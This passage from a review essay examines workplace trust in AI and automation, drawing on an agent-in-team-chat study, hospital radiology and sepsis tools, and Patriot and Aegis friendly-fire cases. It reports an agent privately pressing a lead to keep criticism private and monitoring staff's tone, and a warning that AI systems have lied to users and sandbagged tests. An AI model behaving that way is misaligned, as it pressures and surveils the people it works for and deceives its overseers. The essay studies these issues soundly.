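| AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | 16% |

Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, whereas experience of software engineering made no significant difference. This fits the idea that trust grows with use, but people who are happy to delegate may also use AI more, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do more than make suggestions. Developers also accepted less autonomy in mentoring, communication and similar work than in coding. Team Agent was built largely to help people communicate and coordinate, so it took the initiative in some of the work where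 the Microsoft developers were most reluctant to let AI act autonomously.

People can give an agent more freedom without watching it less. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer individual steps but interrupted it more often. An interruption may therefore mean that a user has learned when to step in rather than lost trust in the agent.

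### When skill at one task says little about another

Promoting human employees in steps works partly because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can trace a difficult software fault can usually also follow social norms. But one participant said that agents could be great at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong". Another reported that Team Agent had found a fault in a way that probably no human would have tried, but complained that it misdiagnosed other situations and cluttered documents with the results.

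This makes it hard to decide what counts as an easy first task. Team chat is a safe assignment for a new employee, but Team Agent made many of its blunders there. A team that started with chat might give up on an agent that could have been valuable for debugging. If the agent did well at debugging first, the team might trust it in chat too soon.

A team could grant autonomy separately for each kind of task, in line with Lee and See's advice to match trust to each function. That takes longer than judging the agent as a whole. People also need to know whether a correction will last, which was hard to tell with Team Agent. One participant told it to respond less and it replied "Sure", but the participant had no idea what had changed in its memory.

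### Friendliness and the feeling of being watched

Some people liked the agent's friendly manner and others disliked it. The participant whose team had given it a name trusted it more because it seemed to understand the team as people. Another had "never imagined it was going to try to be my friend". When an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking for such criticism to be private in future. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and a colleague concluded that the agent "has a feeling". Such friendliness can increase trust without showing that the agent is competent.

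The agent's private messages about tone alarmed several people. After it objected to the language of a sarcastic joke, a member of the joker's team was "freaked" out. The same participant compared the agent to "big brother", and someone else felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints.

One participant described moving sensitive discussions about hiring into a channel that the agent couldn't see, and another used private chats to keep some independence. A third guessed that the team might be using its main chat less since the agent arrived, but Qadri and colleagues did not check this against the chat records. If people withdraw like this, the agent loses some of the context it needs, which could lead to more mistakes and even less trust.

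Qadri and colleagues argue that Team Agent gathered and stored data much as employees' existing email and chat systems did. On this view, people felt watched because the agent behaved like a colleague. That explanation is incomplete, because an email system doesn't pass on the link to an unfinished poster or comment on a joke. People had reason to worry about what the agent would do with the information, even if the company had already stored all of it.

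### What the interviews can establish

The study's main strength is that its teams existed before the agent arrived, whereas most experiments bring strangers together. But its participants worked for one company where people are used to trying out new technology, and most were engineers. It also covers only one agent, which had an unusually wide range of powers. Interviews about other workplace AI, including those in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), suggest that workers' concerns about control and accountability change with how much authority the system has.

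The people who built Team Agent co-wrote the paper. The interviewers worked for the same company but had no part in designing or deploying the agent. They chose the participants, analysed the interviews and decided how to frame the paper, while the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The interviewers explained this separation to participants. Many of the quotations are harsh, which suggests that the separation worked reasonably well, though some employees may still have been cautious about criticising their employer's product.

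Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. In October 2026, it announced an agent that works inside Gmail, Docs, Chat and Calendar (Kurian, 2026, *Gemini at Work 2026*). *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that such agents will have their own Gmail accounts. Neither source links the product to Team Agent. Qadri and colleagues reported the agent's failures, so any commercial influence more likely affected the questions they asked. They focus mostly on how organisations should introduce such agents and less on whether a team would be better off without one.

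A more basic limitation is that the researchers did not measure trust. They had participants' accounts of trusting or distrusting the agent, but no ratings that could be compared between people or over time. The study also had no comparison group, such as teams whose agent spoke only when asked. The complaints could therefore stem from the agent's initiative, persona, errors or novelty.

A smaller study, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), shows what repeated measurements can add. It randomly assigned 17 student teams to one of two AI teammates and followed them through weekly sessions of about ten minutes. One agent challenged the group when it agreed too quickly, and the other encouraged quiet members to contribute. Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful in every session analysed. Yet teams with the encouraging agent rated their own collaboration lower than the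 other teams rated theirs at the start, and higher by the end.

Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they found the agent. Their ratings rose in sessions when it contributed more. This suggests that a participant who had used Team Agent for a week might have answered very differently in an interview a few months later. But the students rated helpfulness, not trust, and the encouraging agent may not have caused the improvement in collaboration. The teams that found their agent least helpful improved most, possibly because shared annoyance with it brought them closer.

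### From complaints to recommendations

Qadri and colleagues' recommendations go further than their evidence, because they did not test any of them as a remedy.

| What they recommend | What participants reported | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let teams decide whether to adopt an agent | People who felt they had a say were more patient | Whether choice caused the patience |
| Release autonomy gradually | Some teams set their own limits, and several people wanted more of them | Whether gradual release leads to better-judged trust |
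| Give agents separate permissions, label their actions and make these easy to undo | The agent left unwanted comments and created documents that nobody read | Whether people would notice and undo mistakes in time |
| Agree on a code of conduct and on who answers for the agent | One participant proposed a code, and another compared the agent to an intern with nine bosses | Whether a code could cover unwritten rules |
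| Let teams adjust the agent's personality | Some liked its friendliness and others found it fake | What to do when members of one team disagree |

Of the paper's recommendations, the advice on adoption has the weakest support for how firmly it is stated. Qadri and colleagues write that forced adoption "actively erodes" the sense of ownership that trust requires, but they illustrate this with only two dissatisfied participants. A company with 20 teams could test the claim by recruiting teams willing to accept either arrangement, then letting a random half decide when and how the agent joins and deciding for the rest. The same trial could have some agents only answer requests at first, and measure trust before and after they begin to act unprompted.

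Letting each team decide would also not protect everyone in it. If eight people vote for an agent that sends private messages and one votes against, the one who objected still has the agent in her team chat. She would need her own setting for private messages, and someone would have to tell her it exists.

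## Evidence from hospitals and armed forces

Mistakes in hospitals and armed forces can kill people, whereas Team Agent's mistakes mostly waste its colleagues' time and embarrass them. Staff in hospitals and armed forces also work within formal ranks, training requirements and liability rules. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with people who use AI or older automation, and from accident investigations.

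### A radiology department in Brisbane

Radiologists at a large public hospital in Brisbane were unenthusiastic about a commercial AI that marks possible abnormalities on chest scans. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) conducted 43 interviews with consultants (senior specialists), registrars (doctors training to become specialists) and the radiographers who take the scans. They held 16 interviews in the year before the rollout, 9 during its eight weeks and 18 in the year after.

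Staff received little training. One registrar remembered a single meeting announcing the AI, and another knew nothing about the software when first encountering it. The vendor gave a demonstration during the rollout, but not everyone attended. Doctors had to work out what the AI's marks on scans meant, and many were wrong, including one that circled faeces in the bowel.

Some doctors used hospital ranks to describe how far they trusted the AI. A registrar called it "too junior", and a senior consultant compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". A registrar's work is still useful if someone checks it, and some radiologists came to use the AI for a second look after reading the scan themselves, while others ignored it.

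Liability gave the radiologists another reason for caution. Nobody had settled whether the vendor or the radiologist would be liable for the AI's mistakes, and one consultant said that radiologists have to comment on anything that appears on the screen. Another said that reporting every little dot would produce a ten-page report that nobody would read. If a radiologist dismisses an AI mark that later proves to be a tumour, the mark is evidence against her. If she had missed the same tumour without the AI, there would be no such record. She might therefore prefer not to open the AI's images, even if she thinks the AI is useful to patients.

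Naicker and colleagues counted 56 barriers to using the AI in the first set of interviews, 55 in the second and 82 in the third. These totals are misleading because the number of interviews also changed. Barriers per interview rose from 3.5 to 6.1 during the rollout, then fell to 4.6. Factors that helped people use the AI rose from 1.1 per interview to 1.6 and then 1.8.

Another possible explanation for the mistrust is that the AI performed poorly. Naicker and colleagues argue that poor planning made its technical faults harder to tolerate, and that early mistrust persisted even after performance improved. But they also report unresolved problems with accuracy and speed in the final interviews, so some of the later mistrust may have been justified. They did not measure the AI's accuracy or how often radiologists looked at its output. Only nine people were interviewed more than once, so it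 is hard to distinguish lasting mistrust from a change in who was interviewed.

### A sepsis alarm that clinicians trusted

Two earlier studies looked at software that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Sepsis is easy to miss and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States between October 2018 and April 2019. The clinicians used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which estimates each patient's risk from the medical record. They liked it, although none of them fully understood how it worked and some misunderstood it. They had learned what to expect by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients. Many had also started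 using it because a colleague or department head endorsed it or because they had read about its validation. The influence of endorsements fits the laboratory finding that trust in an AI can pass from one colleague to another.

Other clinicians put more weight on explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of surveyed acute-care staff agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust. The two findings are compatible, because people may want an explanation when an AI is new to them and stop missing it once they have seen a year of its results and a department head vouches for it. TREWS did offer some information on the factors behind its scores, but clinicians said they had little time to look at it.

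In two years of data from five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. The Brisbane radiologists lost patience with an AI over its false positives, but these clinicians did not, partly because they were comparing TREWS with the worse system it replaced. That system had kept prompting doctors about patients they had already judged free of sepsis, and at other hospitals fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar rules had the condition.

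Timing probably mattered too. After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's safety team, the developers set TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which a doctor could then check at the bedside. This gave up some warning time, which is a real drawback with sepsis. But an earlier alert helps the patient only if someone acts on it, and Henry and colleagues expected doctors to reject predictions they could not verify.

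The clinicians could question the developers and adjust the alerts to suit their patients, and they considered themselves responsible for every diagnosis. Any of this could explain their trust, as could TREWS being a better product than the Brisbane AI. The study covers one hospital, and its authors' affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company that sells such software. Some of the clinicians also feared that regulators would use systems like this to standardise care, and so push doctors into treating patients against their own judgement, a worry that more accuracy would not remove.

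### The nurses between the model and the doctors

Duke University Hospital took a different approach with its own system, Sepsis Watch. A deep learning model updates every emergency patient's risk of sepsis each hour. Its warnings go to nurses on the rapid response team, who monitor the patients from elsewhere in the hospital, rather than straight to the emergency doctors. When the model flags someone, a nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the senior doctor on duty. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows up to make sure the patient is treated.

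Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the doctors and eight of the nurses, starting four months after the launch. The nurses had worked out their own ways of making the calls. They grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling at the end of a shift. They mentioned details from the chart to show it was not a cold call, and they asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis instead of announcing that the patient had it. One nurse said she didn't argue if the doctor wasn't worried, because "They are the physician."

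Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this repair work. They argue that Sepsis Watch disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses, and that nurses repaired them by managing the doctors' feelings as well as the information. The hospital benefited from this labour, which went largely unnoticed. For an earlier study, Elish (2018) spent about 15 hours observing at Duke and 20 hours interviewing technologists, clinicians and administrators. Kate Kellogg, an MIT ethnographer who also studied the project, makes a similar point about rank. She told Baskin, in *At MIT Sloan, Examining How AI Is and Isn't Improving Health Care*, that doctors resisted the tool because they felt overridden, and that the nurses' chart reviews reduced the interruptions while leaving the diagnosis and orders to the doctor.

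The nurses who passed on the model's warnings clearly got doctors to pay attention, but it is much less clear that they made doctors trust the model. Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they tended to ignore pop-up alerts but paid attention to a person on the telephone. They still trusted the model less than the nurses did, and complained of false alarms and missed patients. One could "bet you money" that ordering blood cultures would bring a call an hour later, so the warning only repeated what the doctor already suspected. Yet doctors who didn't believe a particular warning still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, which suggests that the nurses mostly changed doctors' behaviour.

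The nurses may have trusted the model more partly because they had extensive training in person, while the doctors heard about it by email and in faculty meetings. The programme's staff also sent the nurses data on its success, and several doctors asked for the same kind of feedback. The two groups saw different evidence too. One nurse described patients arriving in intensive care after Sepsis Watch had flagged them, whereas one doctor remembered two patients who went to intensive care without any call. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven doctors, which might account for part of the gap. The doctors may also have been right that a model adds little in a department where, as one of them said, everyone thinks about sepsis all the time.

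Doctors here also worried about malpractice claims if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. A nurse recalled that in the early days they asked whether the calls were some kind of "lawsuit type of thing". A call from a colleague is even harder to disregard than a circle on a scan, because someone else knows the doctor heard the warning. The worry eased as the nurses and doctors got used to each other.

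The arrangement had drawbacks. Calls interrupted doctors who were busy with other patients. Nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which lost some of the time gained by the model's early warning. They also could not explain some of the scores that doctors asked about. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. No comparison group received the same warnings directly, so doctors who preferred calls were comparing them with older alerts from memory.

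Rank can also put pressure on staff to follow an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly patient with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse, who outranked him on that shift, told him to follow it, and he refused. If he had obeyed, he would have relied on the alert without trusting it.

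### Pilots whose aircraft can take over

The closest military equivalent to these interviews concerns the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which does not need anyone's agreement to act. When it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes the controls, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. Pilots naturally fear interference, since an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger a low-flying aircraft. The system's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

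Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed US Air Force pilots about the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) and reported the first year of their research in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. They also said an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 142 pilots and linked trust to the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation.

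When a squadron hears that the system saved a pilot, it also learns something true about the system, so its trust could come from the story, the system's reliability, or both. Flying with a system that acts on its own is also weak evidence of a pilot's trust. A change in how pilots fly would be better evidence, and Ho and colleagues found that a display cue signalling an upcoming activation might have that effect.

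### How the Army and the Navy set up similar weapons

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is a case of too much trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and about a week later a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without any deaths.

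*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, by comparing Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships. The two weapons have similar capabilities, and both can fire without human action while a person watches and can stop them. Kahn and colleagues used doctrine, manuals and earlier investigations to show that the services ran them very differently.

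| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Preferred decisions by people |
| Identifying an aircraft | Operators leaned on the system's classification | Several qualified sailors worked on it, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Criticised for "rote drills" instead of judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could fail |
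| What went wrong | Operators accepted false identifications in 2003 | A crew misreported correct data in 1988 |

The Army had a sensible reason for its default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to respond. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given operators confidence in the system, and in 2003, according to Kahn and colleagues, they were inclined towards "trusting the system without question". In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode and a person wrongly confirmed the engagement, so requiring human approval did not provide an independent check.

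This habit was especially dangerous in Iraq because there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. Crews were still following doctrine written for missiles, which called for quick reactions. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days of combat there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had recognised every missile but mistaken one friendly sortie in a thousand for a threat, it would have raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. An operator who believed every alarm would have been right only 18% of the time.

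Despite the Navy's caution, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case in which people taught to be sceptical of a system failed to use its correct output.

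That reading has two weaknesses. The manual they cite dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It also advises sailors who are short of time and get no friendly response to assume the contact is an enemy. A crew that followed this advice would doubt its equipment and be more likely to fire, so scepticism about a machine does not always make people cautious with it.

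### Faulty design as a rival explanation

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both accidents to software that contractors developed with little input from the people who would use it. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to calculate this themselves during combat from readings taken at different times, with about four minutes between the airliner's appearance and the decision to fire. An engineer at RCA, the company that built the system, had pushed for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s.

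According to one reconstruction, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew asked for an update on the old number, they would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner. If so, the crew believed the system, and the Vincennes case is poor evidence for the dangers of distrust.

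Patriot's design also had known faults. Its equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly in training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Several Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and Brookings adds that their battery's communications suite was still in transit. An operator in that position has few ways to check a classification, however sceptical her training has made her. After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began studying how vigilant Patriot operators were. After widening the project to cover 20 years of the system's development, the laboratory warned against blaming the operators too much.

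Doctrine and design probably made each other's effects worse. An automatic default is much safer when identification works, and poor identification does less damage when crews have the time and the habit of checking. The comparison cannot show how much each contributed, because the two systems had different missions in wars fifteen years apart, and nobody measured the crews' trust before they fired.

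The evidence about trust is better for the period after the shootdowns. Allied pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. The US military effectively took the system offline after the second fatal shootdown, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Commanders made that decision about everyone's reliance on Patriot, whatever individual operators still thought of it.

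### The limits of accident reports

Investigators study the engagements that went wrong. Three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the 2003 conflict were friendly-fire incidents. If the crews in the other nine accepted the system's judgement just as quickly and hit real targets, the same habit would look like well-placed confidence. To find out whether doctrine produced too much trust, a researcher would need to know how crews behaved when the system was right, and whether crews under other rules caught more of its errors.

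Investigators also know the outcome. Knowing that the aircraft was an airliner, they easily notice every sign that it was climbing, but the Vincennes crew received those signs during a gun battle with Iranian boats and after warnings of an attack that weekend. Evidence from before an accident is more reliable. Three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, the US General Accounting Office published a review that criticised the Navy's testing of Aegis. For example, crews could guess where test threats would come from. The interviews for the review had ended in March 1988, before the shootdown. The RCA engineer's account of the missing indicator is weaker evidence, since he gave it long after the disaster had made his warning look important.

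Who investigates an accident affects what the investigation finds. Military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators, who may be reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. The official 153-page Vincennes report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the contractor RCA. *Machine Failing* corrects for this by looking at contractors, but it too relies mainly on accidents. Its one successful case is the 2021 Kabul airlift, where the Air Force used software it had developed in closer contact with users.

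The Patriot and Aegis systems in these accidents were older automation that applied criteria people had set in advance, and crews could in principle have learned exactly when the friend-or-foe equipment failed. The sepsis models learned their patterns from thousands of patients, and neither the nurses nor the doctors could say why a given patient had scored high. Time pressure, rank and fear of blame will affect how people use such systems much as they affected the use of Patriot, but a drill that lists a system's known faults will be harder to write. CNAS also warns that AI systems have lied to users and deliberately underperformed on tests, whereas Patriot crews only had to consider whether the system had made a mistake.

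## Interviews and surveys about trust in AI at work

Nobody measured how much the Patriot and Aegis crews trusted their systems before the shootdowns. In ordinary workplaces, researchers can ask people about their trust in AI. Interviews let people explain what their trust depends on, and surveys put the same questions to thousands of people. Both methods record what people say, which may differ from what they do.

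### The people behind the system

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven practitioners who develop or manage AI for decisions in areas such as medicine, finance and law. They also interviewed seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, five of them as job applicants. They asked both groups, "How would you define Human-AI trust in your own words?" They also asked the practitioners how they established trust in their AI, and the others whether they had ever trusted AI too much or too little.

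Many of the answers linked trust in AI to other people. Three practitioners stressed users' trust in the developers, and one of them said this trust could begin before the system existed. Two said that people trust a system more when its other users speak well of it. A job applicant linked trust in the system to trust in whoever was using it, and thought that whoever used it should at least tell applicants. Another mentioned Elon Musk: "People trust him and love his personality, so they trust his product." Five people cared about who had issued a system's safety certificate, not just whether it had one.

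Vereschak and colleagues conclude that other people influence trust more than the system's features do. Their interviews show that other people matter, but are weak evidence for the comparison. Both groups also mentioned the AI's performance and errors, which the paper hardly analyses because it concentrates on factors the groups disagreed about. The question put to practitioners referred to the trust of "various stakeholders", which invited them to talk about people. None of the 14 interviewees took part as a user of such a system, so the claims about users' trust come from those who build and sell the products. The experiment on colleagues' influence gives better evidence that trust can pass from one person to another.

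One job applicant distrusted any mixture of people and machines, because nobody had made clear which of them had priority.

### Who decides and who has to explain

*From Tool to Agent* examines what happens to workers when that priority changes. In sessions of about 90 minutes each, 16 US workers showed the researchers the AI they used and described its problems. The study distinguishes three roles for the AI.

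| Role of the AI | Workers interviewed | Who decides | What workers wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Six doctors | The doctor | Warnings about when the AI might be unreliable |
| Arbiter | Five bank employees | The AI approves or refuses loans | Reasons and possible next steps to give customers |
| Manager | Five workers, from a chain's crew members to a marketing manager | The AI's output is the default | A view of how it shares out work over time, and a way to challenge it |

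The bank employees were in the most awkward position. Customers who had been refused a loan were "not asking the system", one said. They asked the employee, who had not made the decision and often could not explain it. A loan officer recalled two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise to the second. If customers' trust in an AI depends on the person using it, as the job applicant suggested, an employee who can't explain a refusal may damage trust in both the employee and the AI.

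The sample can't show whether the AI's role caused these differences, because each role occurred in only one field. Bank employees may want reasons they can give customers because the AI makes the decision, or because dealing with customers is their job. The researchers chose the three fields because AI had a different role in each, so role and field were linked by design. Separating their effects would require a sample that included doctors whose AI makes the decision and bank employees whose AI only advises.

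The management group offers a partial clue. A recruiting director's software only made recommendations, as the doctors' did, but colleagues expected people to follow it, and choosing anything else felt like "the decision that needs defending". The type of output therefore did not determine the software's role. Similarly, the Brisbane radiologists' AI was officially an assistant, but fear of liability made its marks hard to dismiss.

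The study's questions were about needs, and it collected no trust ratings. How much the crew used the scheduling system would be a poor substitute for those ratings. One crew member said they followed the system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to doing what they wanted.

### Trust borrowed from a manager

Some managers have begun to create AI "clones" of themselves, which are trained on their messages and past decisions and can attend meetings or answer staff for them. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about such clones in six workshops.

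Workshop participants expected people's trust in a manager to carry over at first to a clone of that manager. One manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic agent because it would be like talking to someone they knew. If so, staff who distrust their manager should also trust the clone less at first, though the workshops did not test this.

Participants accepted a manager's AI clone passing on simple information or answering questions while the manager was away. They objected when a clone took over one-to-one conversations, which workers read as a sign that their work was unimportant. This lowered their respect for the manager rather than the software, and one asked of a manager who did this, "why would I respect you?" A clone would also remove the casual chat before meetings in which people get to know each other, leaving fewer chances to build the trust that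 the clone depends on.

Managers and workers sometimes disagreed about which human contact mattered. A company vice-president found induction sessions repetitive and was happy for them to be replaced, while a worker with one or two years' experience wanted a real person during induction.

These findings all come from imagined situations. Someone who expects to feel insulted by a clone might get used to it within a month, or might resent it more after it attended her annual review. A company could test the idea of borrowed trust by asking staff how much they trust their manager, then randomly assigning them either a clone of that manager or an equally capable assistant with no connection to the manager.

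### When a colleague passes on an AI's work

Ordinary colleagues can also lose their co-workers' trust through their use of AI. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and then surveyed 1,534 in July and August 2026. This study was separate from the Microsoft survey on how much autonomy developers would accept.

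The survey covered 75 qualities, such as honesty and domain knowledge, and each respondent rated about half of them. One group rated how important each quality was in a person who is "a great co-worker in increasingly AI-native workplaces". The other rated how important it was for an AI "to be great to work with". Respondents wanted 18 qualities clearly more from a person and 19 clearly more from an AI. They expected an AI to already have expertise and show its sources, and a person to take responsibility for the result. In 59% of the comments about AI on nine qualities related to ownership and teamwork, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people. This agrees with the complaint of the bank employees, who were still accountable for decisions they no longer made.

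Respondents could answer an optional question about what they considered "good vs. bad professional practice when a coworker uses AI" on work that reached them. In 64% of the 991 usable answers, respondents said that the sender should read and check the work first. Some stopped trusting senders who didn't. One described losing "respect/trust in that person" and being wary of anything they sent afterwards. A note asking the reader to verify the content made matters worse for some, who felt that the sender had passed the checking on to them.

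Only 12% mentioned telling the recipient that AI was involved. The other 88% were not necessarily indifferent, because people wrote whatever came to mind. Senders also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Choudhuri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who did so were trusted less as a result. Hiding it may avoid that immediate loss of trust, but the sender risks being found out.

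These answers come from one technology company, where about 70% of respondents used AI several times a day. Fewer than 8% of the 20,000 employees invited gave a usable response, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey measured how much people valued each quality, but not how much they trusted any particular AI.

### Who wants an explanation

The studies seem to disagree about whether explanations help. The Microsoft respondents wanted AI to show its sources and uncertainty, and the doctors wanted to know when a scan might confuse it. In Vereschak and colleagues' study, the people who had received AI-assisted decisions were more doubtful about explanations. One said that anyone with time to go through them "would have made the decision themselves in the first place".

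The difference probably depends on what each person can do with an explanation. A doctor can use it to reject the AI's suggestion, but a job applicant remains rejected even after understanding why. Several of these people wanted to negotiate with the system or have it take more account of their circumstances. The bank employees similarly wanted to know, for their customers, which changes might turn a refusal into an approval. A survey that asked everyone whether explanations increase trust would mix these groups.

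### A survey of 47 countries

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online, 32,352 of whom had jobs, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the consulting firm KPMG helped fund it. The figures are almost two years old, and workplace AI has changed a great deal since.

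| Subject or wording | Answers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI at work | "Somewhat", "mostly" or "completely" willing | 52% of employees |
| "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools?" | Every few months or more often, for work | 58% of employees |
| AI training or education | A university course, training at work, or formal or informal training elsewhere | 39% of all respondents |
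| "There are policies and practices to govern the responsible use of AI" | "Somewhat agree" or stronger | 50% in advanced economies, 65% in emerging ones |
| Policy or guidance on generative AI | Employees' own reports | Two in five |

Only employees whose organisations used AI received the statement about policies. Their answers reflected what they believed, and some may not have known about an existing policy, just as the clinician was unsure whether any procedures covered the note-taking software.

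The survey's cut-off points affect its results as much as its wording does. Someone who is "somewhat willing" to trust AI counts as trusting it, and someone who opens a chatbot four times a year counts as a regular user. The survey found that two in three employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. When Gillespie and colleagues compared careless use between age and income groups, they counted people who answered "rarely" as careless users. If they applied the same rule to the two-in-three figure, it includes people who skipped a check once or twice.

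### Using AI without trusting it

In the whole sample, 66% of people used AI regularly, although 54% were wary of trusting it. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% by the later survey, while people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of those countries. Each survey questioned different people, so this shows a change in the population and not in particular individuals.

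Trust was also a weak predictor of how often employees used AI. In a statistical model that included several influences, its coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.23 for organisational support and 0.46 for knowledge of AI and confidence in using it. One reason could be that people use AI for work where mistakes have minor consequences. Another could be pressure from employers. A Microsoft respondent admitted to dumping work into an AI tool "because they tell me to". The practitioners in Vereschak and colleagues' study disagreed about whether use reveals trust. One was content to assume that people trusted the system as long as they used it and didn't complain much. Another pointed out that people might use a system because they have no alternative.

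However, these surveys compare self-reported trust with self-reported use, and neither is a record of behaviour. The Chinese company with a monthly query target could see from its logs which queries were padding, but the staff who sent them would have counted as frequent users in a survey. The interviews with Team Agent's users have the same limitation.

Respondents may also have different systems in mind. Trust in AI at work was 62% to 67% in information technology and finance, but 46% to 48% in health care and the arts. Health workers may be less trusting than programmers, or they may be thinking of a sepsis alarm while programmers think of a coding assistant. Gillespie and colleagues gave all respondents a definition of AI, and for questions about AI in society they randomly assigned each person to consider generative AI, medical AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Random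 assignment would also help with questions about AI at work. Choudhuri and colleagues avoided much of the problem by asking about the generative AI tools that respondents had used in their jobs, but this left out systems such as the scheduling software in *From Tool to Agent*.

### Whether workplace policies create trust

In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, four in five people said that safeguards such as human oversight or independent checks would make them more willing to trust an AI. The strongest predictor of trust in the survey's statistical model was a combination of confidence in institutions and in existing safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues report that the model also holds within organisations, where governance, strategy and training take the place of laws and regulators. This does not necessarily mean that a company can raise trust by writing a policy.

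The influence could also run the other way. Employees who trust an AI may assume that someone has set sensible rules for it, and companies whose staff like AI may adopt more of it and therefore need more rules. Differences between countries could produce the same pattern. People in emerging economies reported both more workplace policies and more trust in AI systems (57%, compared with 39% in advanced economies), so policy and trust could be correlated across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each country. Gillespie and colleagues state that their models show associations, not causes.

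Employers may not need more trust in AI. Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to engage critically with it (a coefficient of −0.24). Those who reported stronger governance were slightly more likely to do so (0.11) and used AI slightly less often (−0.09). Trust may make people careless, or people who check an AI's work may trust it less because they find its mistakes. To separate these explanations, a company could introduce a policy in some branches before others, measure trust before and after, and log how often staff correct the AI's output.

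## What reviews of the research find missing

Researchers who survey trust at work usually question each person once, about whatever AI that person has in mind. Many experiments have similar weaknesses. Most of the experiments that reviewers have counted pair one person with one AI, and very few expose anyone to real danger or give the AI goals that conflict with the person's.

### Five kinds of team under one name

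Hughes and Habli classified teams by four features taken from a classification of human teams: how members depend on each other's work, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how information passes between them. The 53 papers they reviewed contained 54 studies, 42 of which fell into five types.

| Type | Studies | How the team works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI makes a recommendation, then the person in charge decides | An AI suggests what a photograph shows, such as a breed of dog, and a person gives the final answer |
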